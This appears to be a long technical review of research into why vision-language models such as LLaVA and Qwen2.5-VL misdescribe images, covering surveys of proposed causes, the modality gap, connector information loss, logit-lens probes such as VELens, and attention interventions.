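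To test a graph, the researchers changed its features. They gave the model a photograph of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the Mars features, switched on features taken from a photograph of Earth, and got output about Earth. This is good evidence that those features matter, but it comes from only a few cases, which people judged by eye. Human experts also had to group the features into a readable circuit, and it took 20 hours on a high-end GPU to work out what roughly 1,000 features in one graph respond to. The researchers ran the interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the results apply to the original model only as far as the transcoders copy it accurately. Damianos and colleagues' transcoders for the same model missed about 5% of the variance in the MLPs' output.

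## What do the surveys of the field conclude?

The methods described so far can test proposed explanations of a model's errors. Shu and colleagues collect the main explanations proposed for cross-modal misalignment in a survey released as a preprint in January 2025 and published that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They place the causes at three levels: the training data, the model, and inference, when people use the trained model.

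The levels describe when a cause enters, not where in the computation the error arises. The same cause at the data level can therefore lead to different failures. If captions in the training data rarely mention colour, the encoder may never learn to represent the green of an apple, which is a representation failure. Or the encoder may represent the green while the language model learns to ignore it, which is a utilisation failure.

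### Nine proposed causes

Shu and colleagues seldom describe the experiments in the works they cite, so the last column of this table is based on how they present each claim and what the cited works are about.

| Level | Proposed cause | How it could produce errors | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor images and captions | The model learns wrong links between images and words | Argument |
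| Data | Imbalance | A surplus of "yes" answers teaches the model to say "yes" | Observation about datasets, argument about the effect |
| Data | Inconsistency | A caption has a tiger eating a chicken, while the answer to a question about the same image is a duck | Behavioural result |
| Data | False negatives | Training pushes apart images and captions that partly match | Measurement inside contrastive models, argument about the effect |
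| Data | Ambiguity | "The bat hit the ball" could mean an animal or a piece of wood | Argument |
| Model | Ability gap | The language model is stronger than the encoder, so the model relies too much on text | Measurement of attention, argument about its cause |
| Model | Forgetting | Fine-tuning overwrites earlier knowledge | Behavioural result |
| Model | Knowledge conflict | Texts about red tomatoes outweigh the image of a green one | Behavioural result, argument about the mechanism |
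| Inference | Task discrepancy | Users ask for things unlike the training data | Argument |

None of these entries traces a cause from its origin, through the model's internals, to a wrong answer, but some are still plausible. For example, an imbalance in the training answers would explain the original LLaVA's bias towards "yes" on POPE. This could be tested by training the same model on balanced and unbalanced answers and comparing the bias.

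The false-negative argument follows from the contrastive loss, which treats every caption in a batch except the image's own as a mismatch. If a batch contains two photographs of apples on tables, training pushes the first photograph away from the second's caption, even though that caption describes both fairly well. One of the works cited here studies the "modality gap", the separation between image vectors and text vectors in contrastively trained models. It measures the internals of encoders like CLIP, so linking the gap to a wrong answer in LLaVA is an inference.

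Inconsistency may not belong on the list of data problems. The title of the work that Shu and colleagues cite for it, *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models*, suggests that the contradictions are in the models' answers. A model that calls the tiger's prey a chicken in one task and a duck in another is showing a symptom of misalignment, and anything else in the table could be the cause.

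The ability gap combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the encoder is too weak. *RSHallu* (2026), a paper on models for remote-sensing images, offers some behavioural support for this by citing a study in which higher encoder resolution reduced hallucination. The second is that the model relies on the language model because the encoder is weaker. The resolution result doesn't support this claim, because an encoder that misses details would cause errors even if the language model relied on it completely.

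Shu and colleagues also warn that strengthening only the language model could widen the gap and make misalignment worse. Researchers could test this by pairing one encoder with language models of several sizes. In an open review of the preprint, Shi (2025) complained that it didn't discuss how alignment changes with model size.

Shu and colleagues add that forgetting one piece of knowledge can disrupt many related ones and so damage the whole embedding space, but they cite no measurement of this effect. Task discrepancy is hard to dispute, since a model trained mostly on captions might well struggle with questions about spatial relations, but it could equally be classed as a gap in the training data.

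Knowledge conflict is the proposal closest to a claim about mechanism. In the survey's example, the encoder detects that a tomato is green, but the language model was trained mostly on text about red ones. The model might then call the tomato red, contradict itself, or give a made-up explanation about ripeness. That would be a utilisation failure, but the example only assumes that the encoder detected the colour.

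### Too much attention to text, or to the wrong part of the image?

Shu and colleagues report a dispute over attention. The prevailing view is that models attend too much to text and too little to the image. Some researchers instead think that models attend too much to irrelevant image tokens, such as those from the background.

The same model can give too little attention to the image and also attend to the wrong part of it. Suppose an attention head gives 80% of its weight to text, 15% to the background and 5% to the apple. Doubling the image's share would give 30% to the background and 10% to the apple. Moving 10 points from the background to the apple would give the apple 15% and leave the text at 80%. A researcher could compare how these two changes affect the answer.

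It's also unclear how much attention to text would be too much. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens and 30 text tokens, spreading attention evenly across tokens would give the image 95% of the weight. A head that splits its weight equally between image and text gives each text token about 19 times as much as each visual token. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes a metric, Relative Attention per Token, that measures the attention each type of token receives. This makes comparisons clearer, but even attention isn't obviously the right target, because most patches are irrelevant to most questions.

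Some evidence from inside the models supports the prevailing view. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that hallucinated words come with weaker attention patterns in critical layers. But an absent object has no image patches to attend to, so the weak attention could result from the object's absence rather than cause the error. More generally, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) considers it unsettled whether any spatial summary of attention predicts correct answers across model families.

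Both camps mostly use the same repair, contrastive decoding, so its success doesn't settle the dispute. Contrastive decoding compares the model's normal output with its output under worse conditions. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang et al., 2024) describes a version that distorts the image. If "red" stays just as likely when the apple is unrecognisable, the word probably comes from the language prior, and the method lowers its score. The comparison uses only the output probabilities, so it could reduce errors whichever account of attention is right.

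### OPERA and SGD

Two other methods deal with long answers, where the model reads its own earlier sentences as it writes. A small difference in how they explain the problem leads to opposite fixes.

OPERA is based on the hypothesis that the model relies too much on "summary tokens" and too little on visual tokens. Summary tokens are positions in the generated text that later positions draw on heavily, as if they summarised everything before them. If a caption has already mentioned a kitchen table and a bowl, the model might rely on that summary instead of the image and add a knife that isn't there. Dang and colleagues describe OPERA as penalising over-reliance on these tokens while the model chooses its next words.

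Summary-guided decoding (SGD) treats the amount of text as the problem. It summarises the text so far, so that the model has less text to process and can shift its attention back to the image. According to the survey, this differs from OPERA, which discourages reliance on summaries.

Shu and colleagues call these methodologies contradictory, but the contradiction arises partly because they use "summary" to mean different things. OPERA's summary tokens are internal positions that the model relies on, whereas SGD's summary is a shorter text. Both methods are meant to stop accumulated text from crowding out the image, and both could work. The remaining conflict is over whether condensed text is harmful in itself. A researcher could test this by giving a model a long or a short text context, blocking attention to the summary tokens in half of the runs, and counting the invented objects in each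 condition.

### The diagnosis still to come

For future research, Shu and colleagues recommend two ways to diagnose misalignment. Internal decoding, which includes probing and searching for circuits, would help researchers learn "where and how misalignment occurs". Attribution would determine whether an answer depended mainly on the prompt, the image or the language model's stored knowledge.

This recommendation weakens part of their own account. The ability gap and knowledge conflict both depend on which source dominated the answer, so if researchers still need methods to determine that, these causes are hypotheses. The data-level causes are less affected, because a training experiment could show that unbalanced answers cause a "yes" bias without anyone looking inside the model.

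Some of the necessary tools already existed. Shu and colleagues cite Neo and colleagues, whose ablations located object information in LLaVA-1.5, to explain why images and text can be aligned at all, but they do not use the ablations in their account of what causes misalignment. The survey adds a comparison of repairs on POPE and sample descriptions from four models (ChatGPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B) with the errors marked by type, but neither traces an error to a cause.

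In *Review of "Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment"*, Bevara (2025) raised a similar objection to the preprint. He found its explanation of why alignment is possible insightful, but said that it lacked empirical validation and that the coverage of attribution methods was thin. He also suggested testing models on images that contradict what they learned from text, such as the green tomato. The published survey still uses the tomato as an illustration.

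### Does alignment set a ceiling on performance?

Shu and colleagues claim that representational misalignment sets the upper limit on a model's performance, however good its encoder and language model are separately, but they cite no experiment to support this.

The claim is almost certainly true in a weak sense. If nothing in the visual tokens distinguishes a green apple from a red one, the language model can only guess the colour. But representational alignment is about how close vectors are, not how much information they contain. In the earlier example, the image vector (3, 4) and the text vector (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Rotating every image vector by a quarter turn changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and lowers the similarity to −0.28, but no information is lost, because a later layer could learn to rotate the vectors back. Closeness may make the language model's task easier, especially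 when its weights are frozen, but it doesn't strictly limit what the model could do.

The survey's formal argument has a related gap. It treats an image $x_v$ and a text $x_t$ as two observations of the same underlying situation $Z$, and supposes that the encoders $f_v$ and $f_t$ lose nothing relevant:

$$I(Z; f_v(x_v)) = I(Z; x_v), \qquad I(Z; f_t(x_t)) = I(Z; x_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Shu and colleagues conclude that the two representations should be functionally equivalent in meaning, but this doesn't follow. The caption "an apple on a table" doesn't mention colour, so even perfect encoders would give the image and the caption different content. The argument also assumes that the encoder keeps everything relevant, which is in doubt when a model gets the colour wrong.

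The best empirical support comes from a "Law of Vision Representation" that Dang and colleagues mention. Under this law, performance is reported to correlate strongly with two properties, cross-modal alignment and the consistency of the visual representation. This suggests alignment matters, but a correlation with average performance doesn't show what level of alignment maximizes performance, and alignment is only one of the two properties.

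Utilisation failures can also occur below any ceiling. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* summarises work that reports them as "seeing but not believing", and Shu and colleagues themselves accept that inference can introduce misalignment even when the underlying representations are well aligned. Bevara also suggests training a model with different alignment stages included or left out, then measuring both cosine similarity and task performance, which would be a good start on testing the claim.

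### What the other surveys add

Dang and colleagues' survey, from December 2024, divides the field into data, model, and training and inference. These categories resemble Shu and colleagues', but the survey mostly uses them to sort methods for explaining models and gives no matching account of why errors occur. It also places OPERA under "hallucination explainability", although a method can reduce errors without explaining them. Dang and colleagues call for research into how neurons come to respond to the same concept in images and text, which layers handle visual input, and whether explanations are faithful to the model.

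Lin and colleagues' February 2025 survey of mechanistic interpretability is more useful for locating failures, because it organises the evidence by technique. It concludes that methods developed for language models transfer to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments. It cites a finding that hallucinated objects have lower confidence under the logit lens. Shu and colleagues' table of causes mostly lacks internal measurements of this kind. Lin and colleagues also briefly discuss safety, including work on hidden states involved in safety mechanisms, whereas Shu and colleagues' causes concern only answers that don't match the image.

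Lin and colleagues also call the extraction of task-specific circuits "still an open problem" for multimodal models, and they find no unified benchmark for interpretability methods and no reliable one for hallucination detection. Yang and colleagues have since begun work on circuits in Gemma 3-4B.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar scheme of data, training and inference to text-only models, and concludes that weaknesses from earlier stages can carry through to the final output. Because the scheme works just as well without images, it can organise the possible causes but can't show which ones depend on the image encoder or the connector.

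More specialised papers from 2026 suggest that the favoured explanation has changed little. *RSHallu* reports that researchers widely attribute hallucination to modality bias, an uneven reliance on one type of input, and *HalluScope* (2026) reports that they commonly blame language priors and biases in the pre-training data. *HalluScope* also finds that most methods don't diagnose the location, type and cause of an error together. *ReactBench* (2026) partly addresses this gap with a benchmark built around four causes of hallucination in images. Its scores can show which conditions make a model fail, but confirming the presumed cause would still require evidence from inside the model.

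## What is lost before the language model reads the image?

A vision-language model can lose visual evidence in two places before its language model processes the image. The encoder may fail to capture a detail, or the connector may drop it while turning the encoder's vectors into visual tokens. Either would be a representation failure. Missing information is hard to measure directly, so researchers often measure something easier, such as the distance between image and text vectors or how much the connector rearranges the image vectors.

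### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP and similar models put images and texts in separate regions of the space they are meant to share. They called this separation the modality gap. The usual measure is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For $N$ images with vectors $x_i$ and captions with vectors $y_i$, it is

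$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \right\rVert$$

A large gap, like a low cosine similarity, doesn't have to mean that information is missing. Suppose an encoder puts a green apple at (3, 1) and a red one at (3, −1), and the captions "green apple" and "red apple" at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The gap is 6, three times the distance between the two apples. Each image is still closer to its own caption (6) than to the other one (about 6.3), and the second coordinate gives the colour exactly. Adding 6 to the first coordinate of both captions would close the gap without changing the colour information.

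Real encoders seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, with an extra term that encourages features to respond equally to an image and its caption. Most features responded to both. A few very strong ones responded only to images or only to text, and removing the single-modality features nearly closed the gap. In five of the six encoders, removing them barely affected how well images were matched to captions (about 0.02 or less on the paper's measure of lost recall), but the loss was 0.125 in CLIP ViT-B/32.

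This is good evidence that distance and information are different, but matching tests only the information that images and captions share. One of the image-only features responded to badly cropped photographs. Captions rarely mention cropping, so the test wouldn't detect the loss of this feature, although a user might well ask about cropping. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied encoders on their own and leave open whether the result holds for models that generate text.

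The gap may still do some harm. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, compared 98 contrastive models and found that smaller gaps went with better performance once they controlled for factors such as model size. Without those controls, models with larger gaps performed slightly better, apparently because of these other factors. Attempts to close the gap in a trained model have had mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues closed it by deleting the few dimensions that most separate images from text, but performance fell. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes the same problem with an earlier method that shifts one set of vectors towards the other. However, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, report that their methods for reducing the gap improve retrieval and other tasks.

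The cause of the gap may be more useful for explaining errors. Liang and colleagues traced it to initialisation. An untrained encoder's outputs all fall in a narrow cone, the two encoders start with different cones, and contrastive training keeps them apart. But Schrodi and colleagues found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one. They attribute it to an information imbalance, because a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. The image doesn't indicate which details the caption will include, so the image encoder learns to favour what captions usually name, mostly objects. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with varied colour, size and thickness. They kept the images fixed, changed how many of these attributes the captions mentioned, and found that the imbalance drove both the gap and the bias towards objects.

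All of this concerns the encoder's shared space with text, which the image leaves when it passes through the connector.

### What the connector changes

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) measured how three connectors change the encoder's output. The connector in LLaVA (7 billion parameters) is a two-layer network that converts each patch separately. The connector in Idefics2 (open-weight, 8 billion parameters) uses attention to condense 576 patch vectors into 64. The connector in Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) merges each block of four patches into one visual token.

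In their first test, they averaged each image's patch vectors, found its $k$ nearest neighbours (the most similar images) before and after the connector, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. If two of an apple photograph's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 67%. Across three datasets, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of the neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%.

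The second test tries to undo the connector. Li and colleagues trained a network $f_\theta$ for each model to recover the original patch vectors from the visual tokens. The loss for a patch at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}(x,i,j) = \left\lVert \psi(x)_{(i,j)} - f_\theta\big(C(\psi(x))\big)_{(i,j)} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\psi$ is the encoder and $C$ the connector. A high loss marks a patch whose features are hard to recover. The table gives the main results. The bird rows come from a collection of 200 species, where the task was to find other photographs of the same species, and the last two rows use COCO photographs.

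| Measure | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per image, before → after | 576 → 576 | 576 → 64 | 576 → 144 |
| Neighbours kept (birds) | 40% | 39% | 8% |
| Species found in top five, before → after | 21.8% → 17.2% | 30.8% → 25.3% | 11.7% → 26.4% |
| Average reconstruction loss | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Correlation of loss with caption quality | −0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-VL is the clearest warning against treating rearrangement as loss. It kept the fewest neighbours, yet its bird retrieval more than doubled after the connector. The Qwen developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, and Li and colleagues suspect that this, along with the merging of patches, made the later vectors more meaningful. For the other two models retrieval did get worse. The paper's text puts LLaVA's fall in top-five retrieval at 41.4%, but the figures above give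 21%. (The larger number matches the fall in top-one retrieval under a different similarity measure.)

The reconstruction losses are hard to compare between models. Li and colleagues normalised the vectors before training, so if the reported loss is an average over vector entries, a network that ignored its input and always predicted the average would score about 1. Qwen's loss is 1.069 on all five datasets they report. That looks more like the reconstruction network failing to learn than the connector destroying all the information, especially since retrieval improved. The loss also depends on the reconstruction network's design. They used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and a transformer for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its loss on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237 with the same connector. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the loss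 comes from the connector or from the network trying to reverse it.

The loss correlates only weakly with performance, despite the abstract's claim that areas of high loss "reliably predict" where models struggle. For Idefics2's captions, the rank correlation is −0.21, which means that loss accounts for under 5% of the variation in their ranking. For LLaVA's captions, it accounts for under 1%. The relationship is easier to see at the extremes. On COCO, Idefics2 scored 66 for caption quality on the quarter of images with the lowest loss and 41 on the quarter with the highest. LLaVA scored 87 and 74.

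The most relevant test uses VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which the region that answers each question is marked. In LLaVA, higher reconstruction loss inside that region was associated with lower accuracy, while higher loss elsewhere was associated with slightly higher accuracy. This would be expected if the connector sometimes drops the detail a question needs. In one case LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and the patches covering that number were among the ten with the highest loss. In Idefics2, higher loss anywhere in the image was associated with lower accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. Blurred text could also explain the LLaVA result, since it may be both hard to reconstruct and hard to read. A more direct test would probe for the answer before and after the connector.

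Some indirect evidence also suggests that connectors aren't simply too small. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* compares the usual first stage of connector training, which uses images paired with captions, with an alternative called PORTAL. The two performed about equally, and a connector with about 19 times the capacity gave the paired training no overall advantage.

### Can the language model make up for a weak encoder?

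Damage to the visual tokens may matter less if the language model can repair it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear or a horse's tail. A patch of fur is hard to identify on its own, so the model has to combine it with information from the rest of the image. They used 567 photographs with 2,840 marked parts and tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, BakLLaVA 7B and the much smaller TinyLLaVA, which all use CLIP as their encoder.

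The researchers applied the logit lens to the patches covering each part and recorded how highly its name ranked among all the words in the vocabulary. Their score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log |V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and they kept the best score among the part's patches. With LLaVA's 32,000 or so entries, 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place and 0.9 to about third. LLaVA-1.5 13B averaged between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the type of animal.

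They then used attention knockout to block attention between each part and the rest of the image, in the encoder, in the language model or in both. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder had normally already added most of the context. Blocking it in both caused a large drop. Blocking it only in the encoder left the scores much closer to normal than to that low point, apparently because the language model gathered the missing context itself.

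Recovery depended on the size of the language model and on how many of CLIP's 24 layers had their attention blocked. With the last six blocked, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered almost completely, while the 7-billion-parameter models did not. Blocking the last 18 was nearly as harmful as blocking all 24. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract low-level visual features that the language model can't rebuild. But the comparison shows only that keeping attention in those six layers barely helps when the rest are blocked.

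These results show that the language model can recover missing context, which is easier than recovering missing detail. The pixels of the cat's ear still reached the language model, and so did the vectors for the rest of the cat. A model that can identify the top of a cat's head can make a good guess at "ear". But if the encoder has lost an apple's colour, nothing else in the photograph reveals that the apple is green. The scores also come from the logit lens, not the models' answers, so they don't show how many errors the compensation prevents.

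Takishita and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could identify the parts using its own text encoder. CLIP did far worse than LLaVA, which uses the same kind of image encoder, even with a technique that focused CLIP on the right region. CLIP's failure to match an image with the right text is therefore weak evidence that the image vectors lack the information.

### A text-like component in the visual tokens

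*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that image vectors can be too close to text inside the language model, whereas the modality gap suggests that they are too far from it. On this account, training pushes the visual tokens towards the space of word vectors and gives them a component that reflects general patterns of language. The paper calls this over-alignment.

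To find the component, they collected captions from the pretraining data, converted them into vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The top directions were nearly the same for every text dataset they tried. They then removed the top $k$ directions from each visual token $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v - m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

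Here $m$ is the average text vector and $k_i$ is the $i$-th direction. If $m$ is zero and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), a visual token at (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The removal needs no training, and it had these effects:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before → after | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score (higher is better) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| CHAIR, invented objects per object mentioned | 10.4% → 8.2% | 15.8% → 13.0% |
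| CHAIR, captions with an invented object | 35.2% → 29.8% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| Recall of objects in captions | 67.1% → 67.5% | 77.9% → 75.1% |
| AMBER, invented objects in captions | 5.1% → 4.2% | 9.2% → 6.7% |

The Qwen result is more convincing because the model invented fewer objects while naming as many real ones. LLaVA's recall fell by almost three points, so part of its improvement may come from mentioning less. On POPE, both models gained only about a point. In a further test on photographs with a dining table but without common companions such as a cup or a person, removing the component cut the rate of invented companions by more than half on average. This supports the idea that the component contributes to the language prior.

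Saini and colleagues also fine-tuned the connectors with the top two directions removed throughout. On TextCaps, a captioning dataset of images that contain text, LLaVA scored 63.8 out of 100, compared with 60.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Qwen scored 78.8, compared with 77.1.

It's less clear that the component is linguistic, or that it hides visual evidence in the way they propose. They don't report comparing its removal with the removal of random directions, or of the directions along which the visual tokens vary most. Removing either of these might also help if a few very large components of any kind interfere with the later layers.

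Their probe results suggest that the information was not lost. A linear probe for 80 types of object worked better at every layer after the removal. Deleting directions from a vector can't add information to it, and anything a linear probe can read from the reduced vector could in principle be read by a linear probe from the original. The evidence must therefore already have been there in a form that was harder to extract, which makes over-alignment closer to a utilisation failure than to a representation failure.

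### Fine detail, attributes and counting

The best evidence for loss at this stage concerns fine detail, though it is still modest. LLaVA's errors on VizWiz were associated with high loss in the patches that contained the answer. When Takishita and colleagues blocked most of the encoder's layers, the language model couldn't make up for everything the encoder missed. Higher encoder resolution also reduced hallucination in the study cited in *RSHallu*. However, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that models use visual details much better when they can name them, and that fine-tuning on the task can teach more general visual skills. A model that fails to compare two unfamiliar shapes may therefore have encoded both.

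There is better evidence that errors on attributes come from training than from lost information. The digit experiments suggest that sparse captions are the cause, but Schrodi and colleagues also found that a stronger bias towards objects didn't in itself make models worse at attributes. Veikherman and colleagues tested generative models on properties such as colour, material and shape, and attributed only about 16% of LLaVA's errors and 30% of Qwen's to missing visual evidence.

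The evidence that errors arise before the language model reads the image is weakest for counting. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones on Go boards. On boards with 50 to 99 stones its accuracy was zero, even though it could count that many characters in text. A probe on the encoder's output still detected each stone, and adding up its detections gave the right total on boards with as many as 120. Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards, with some noise in the encoder. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) found that when InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL models gave a wrong count, probes could often recover the right one from inside the model.

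The Go boards were an easy case for the encoder, because Pang and colleagues sized each stone to fit exactly one visual token. The probe also did only part of the task, because the researchers added up its outputs themselves. The encoder might still fail to separate overlapping apples in a photograph of a fruit bowl.

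## How often does the model hold the right evidence and not use it?

A better encoder won't fix an error if the model's encoder has already captured the evidence for the right answer. Developers therefore need to know what share of a model's errors are these utilisation failures. The most direct estimate, from Veikherman and colleagues, is 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about colour, material and shape. Nobody can directly observe whether a set of vectors contains enough evidence for an answer, so the researchers estimate the share with a probe, then calculate how much an imperfect probe could skew the estimate.

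### How VELens looks for evidence

The probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), checks whether the model has located the object and whether the vectors at that location favour the right attribute. For example, if the question is "What is the colour of the apple?" and the right answer is green, the vectors at the apple's location must favour green.

The attribute half uses the logit lens. At every layer of the language model, it ranks the whole vocabulary for each visual token inside the apple's annotated box. It takes the best rank among four forms of "green" (with and without a capital letter and a leading space) and compares it with the ranks of the other colours. The score of visual token $k$ at layer $l$ is

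$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbb{1}\{\text{rank}_l(k,u) > r_l(k)\}$$

where $r_l(k)$ is the best rank of "green" and $T^-$ is the set of competing tokens. The test uses eleven colours, so there are ten competitors with four forms each, or 40 tokens. If 34 of them rank below "green", the score is 0.85. "Green" could be in 5,000th place and still score 1, as long as every other colour ranks lower.

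VELens averages these scores over the box to get one number per layer. A logistic regression then uses the numbers from all the layers to predict whether evidence for "green" is present. Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate regression for each attribute value, using objects that annotators had labelled as having or lacking that value.

The most accurate version of the object half uses attention instead of the logit lens. It compares how much attention the word "apple" in the question gives to visual tokens inside and outside the box. This separated the two regions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen. (AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The attention version tests location more than recognition, since the word could attend to the right place even if the vectors there contained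 little about apples. VELens reports evidence for an answer only if both halves detect it.

The data are 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection of cluttered scenes that average more than 17 labelled objects each. The models chose from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes, listed in random order. On held-out examples, the combined probe reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Shape was the hardest attribute, perhaps because a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden but not that it is round.

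Ordinary linear probes did nearly as well as VELens on Qwen's attributes, but clearly worse on LLaVA's. Unlike the probes, VELens can test for a value it was never trained on, because it needs only the word for that value and the competing words.

### From a probe to a bound

The 84.4% is the share of LLaVA's errors on which VELens detected evidence for the correct answer. It would equal the true share of utilisation failures, $\mu$, if the probe made no mistakes or if its mistakes cancelled out.

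To allow for mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues run the probe on two altered versions of each image. One weakens the evidence and the other strengthens it, and neither should change the right answer. Let $D$ be the share of errors with detected evidence on the original images, $D_-$ the share on the weakened images and $D_+$ the share on the strengthened ones. Then

$$1 - \frac{1-D}{1-D_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{D}{D_+}$$

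Suppose the probe detects evidence on 80% of errors. On the same errors, it detects evidence 20% of the time after the object is blurred and 95% of the time after the object is highlighted. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%.

The lower bound comes from counting the errors on which the probe finds nothing. Representation failures make up $1-\mu$ of all errors. If the probe finds nothing on at least a share $1-D_-$ of these failures, such cases make up at least $(1-\mu)(1-D_-)$ of all errors. This can't exceed $1-D$, the share of all errors on which the probe finds nothing, and rearranging gives the bound. The upper bound follows from the same argument applied to detections.

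Both bounds rest on an assumption that the paper calls probe dominance. When the evidence is missing from the original representation, the probe must find nothing at least as often as it does on the weakened images. When the evidence is present, the probe must detect it at least as often as it does on the strengthened images. Researchers can't check this assumption directly because they would need to know whether the representation contains the evidence, which is what they are trying to estimate.

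Veikherman and colleagues weakened the evidence by adding 30% random noise inside the object's box and strengthened it by blurring everything outside. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is much less informative. For LLaVA, blurring the surroundings raised detection only to 88.8%, which would put the bound at about 95%.

The probe does respond to the image, since at 90% noise it detected evidence on only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors. But noise may be a poor substitute for missing evidence, because it damages everything in the box, including clues that are only correlated with the answer. In a real representation failure, the encoder might lose a banana's colour but still capture that it is a banana, and banana vectors may favour "yellow" anyway. The probe would then detect evidence that isn't there, perhaps more often than it does on noisy images,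 so the true share could be below the supposed lower bound.

The published bounds imply that the probe still detected evidence on about 31% of LLaVA's errors and 23% of Qwen's after the noise was added. For the lower bound to fall to 50%, the probe would have to wrongly detect evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's representation failures, but only 40% of Qwen's. The claim that most errors are utilisation failures therefore looks fairly safe for LLaVA on these questions and less safe for Qwen.

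### What counts as an error, and as evidence

The labels could also inflate the estimate. Veikherman and colleagues merged 61 colour labels into 11, 50 materials into 15 and 20 shapes into 5, using groupings that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proposed. "Beige" became white, "off white" became gray, and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown or a stop sign round is therefore marked wrong. The probe was trained on the same labels, so it may have learned to classify octagons as triangular. A reasonable answer from the model would then count as a utilisation failure. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, which is a lot for questions this simple, but it's unclear how many of these errors come from the labels.

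Another difficulty is that VELens combines evidence from every layer, including the last. In Qwen, evidence for material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence for colour rose sharply near the end. A visual token's vector after the final layer can't affect the answer, because no later attention step uses it. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the colour information must have been present earlier, but it may not have been in a form that the text positions could use. This still counts as a utilisation failure, although the best remedy might be to train the model to make colour available earlier rather than to attend more to the image.

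### Does more attention to the object help?

If the model has the right evidence but doesn't use it, increasing its attention to that evidence should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the pre-softmax attention scores from every text token to the visual tokens inside the object's box, at every layer and in every head. This multiplies the weight of those visual tokens by about 7.4 relative to all other tokens.

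This intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong. A stronger intervention corrected more errors but made about 10% of the correct answers wrong.

The two-to-one difference suggests that VELens sorts errors in a meaningful way. It doesn't show that the sorting is accurate, because errors without detected evidence may involve harder questions, such as those about very small objects. Some corrections may also be luck, since a model that drops a wrong shape and picks one of the other four at random will be right a quarter of the time. Boosting attention to a different region of the image would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one.

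Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained after the push. This is expected if the word "apple" was already attending mostly to the apple in the image, as the object half of the probe requires. In those cases, the problem may be in how the model uses the information after attending to it, or in the probe.

### Removing the evidence instead

Input perturbation offers another test. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The measure, called the Visual Sensitivity Index, is

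$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{blur}}, q)\big)$$

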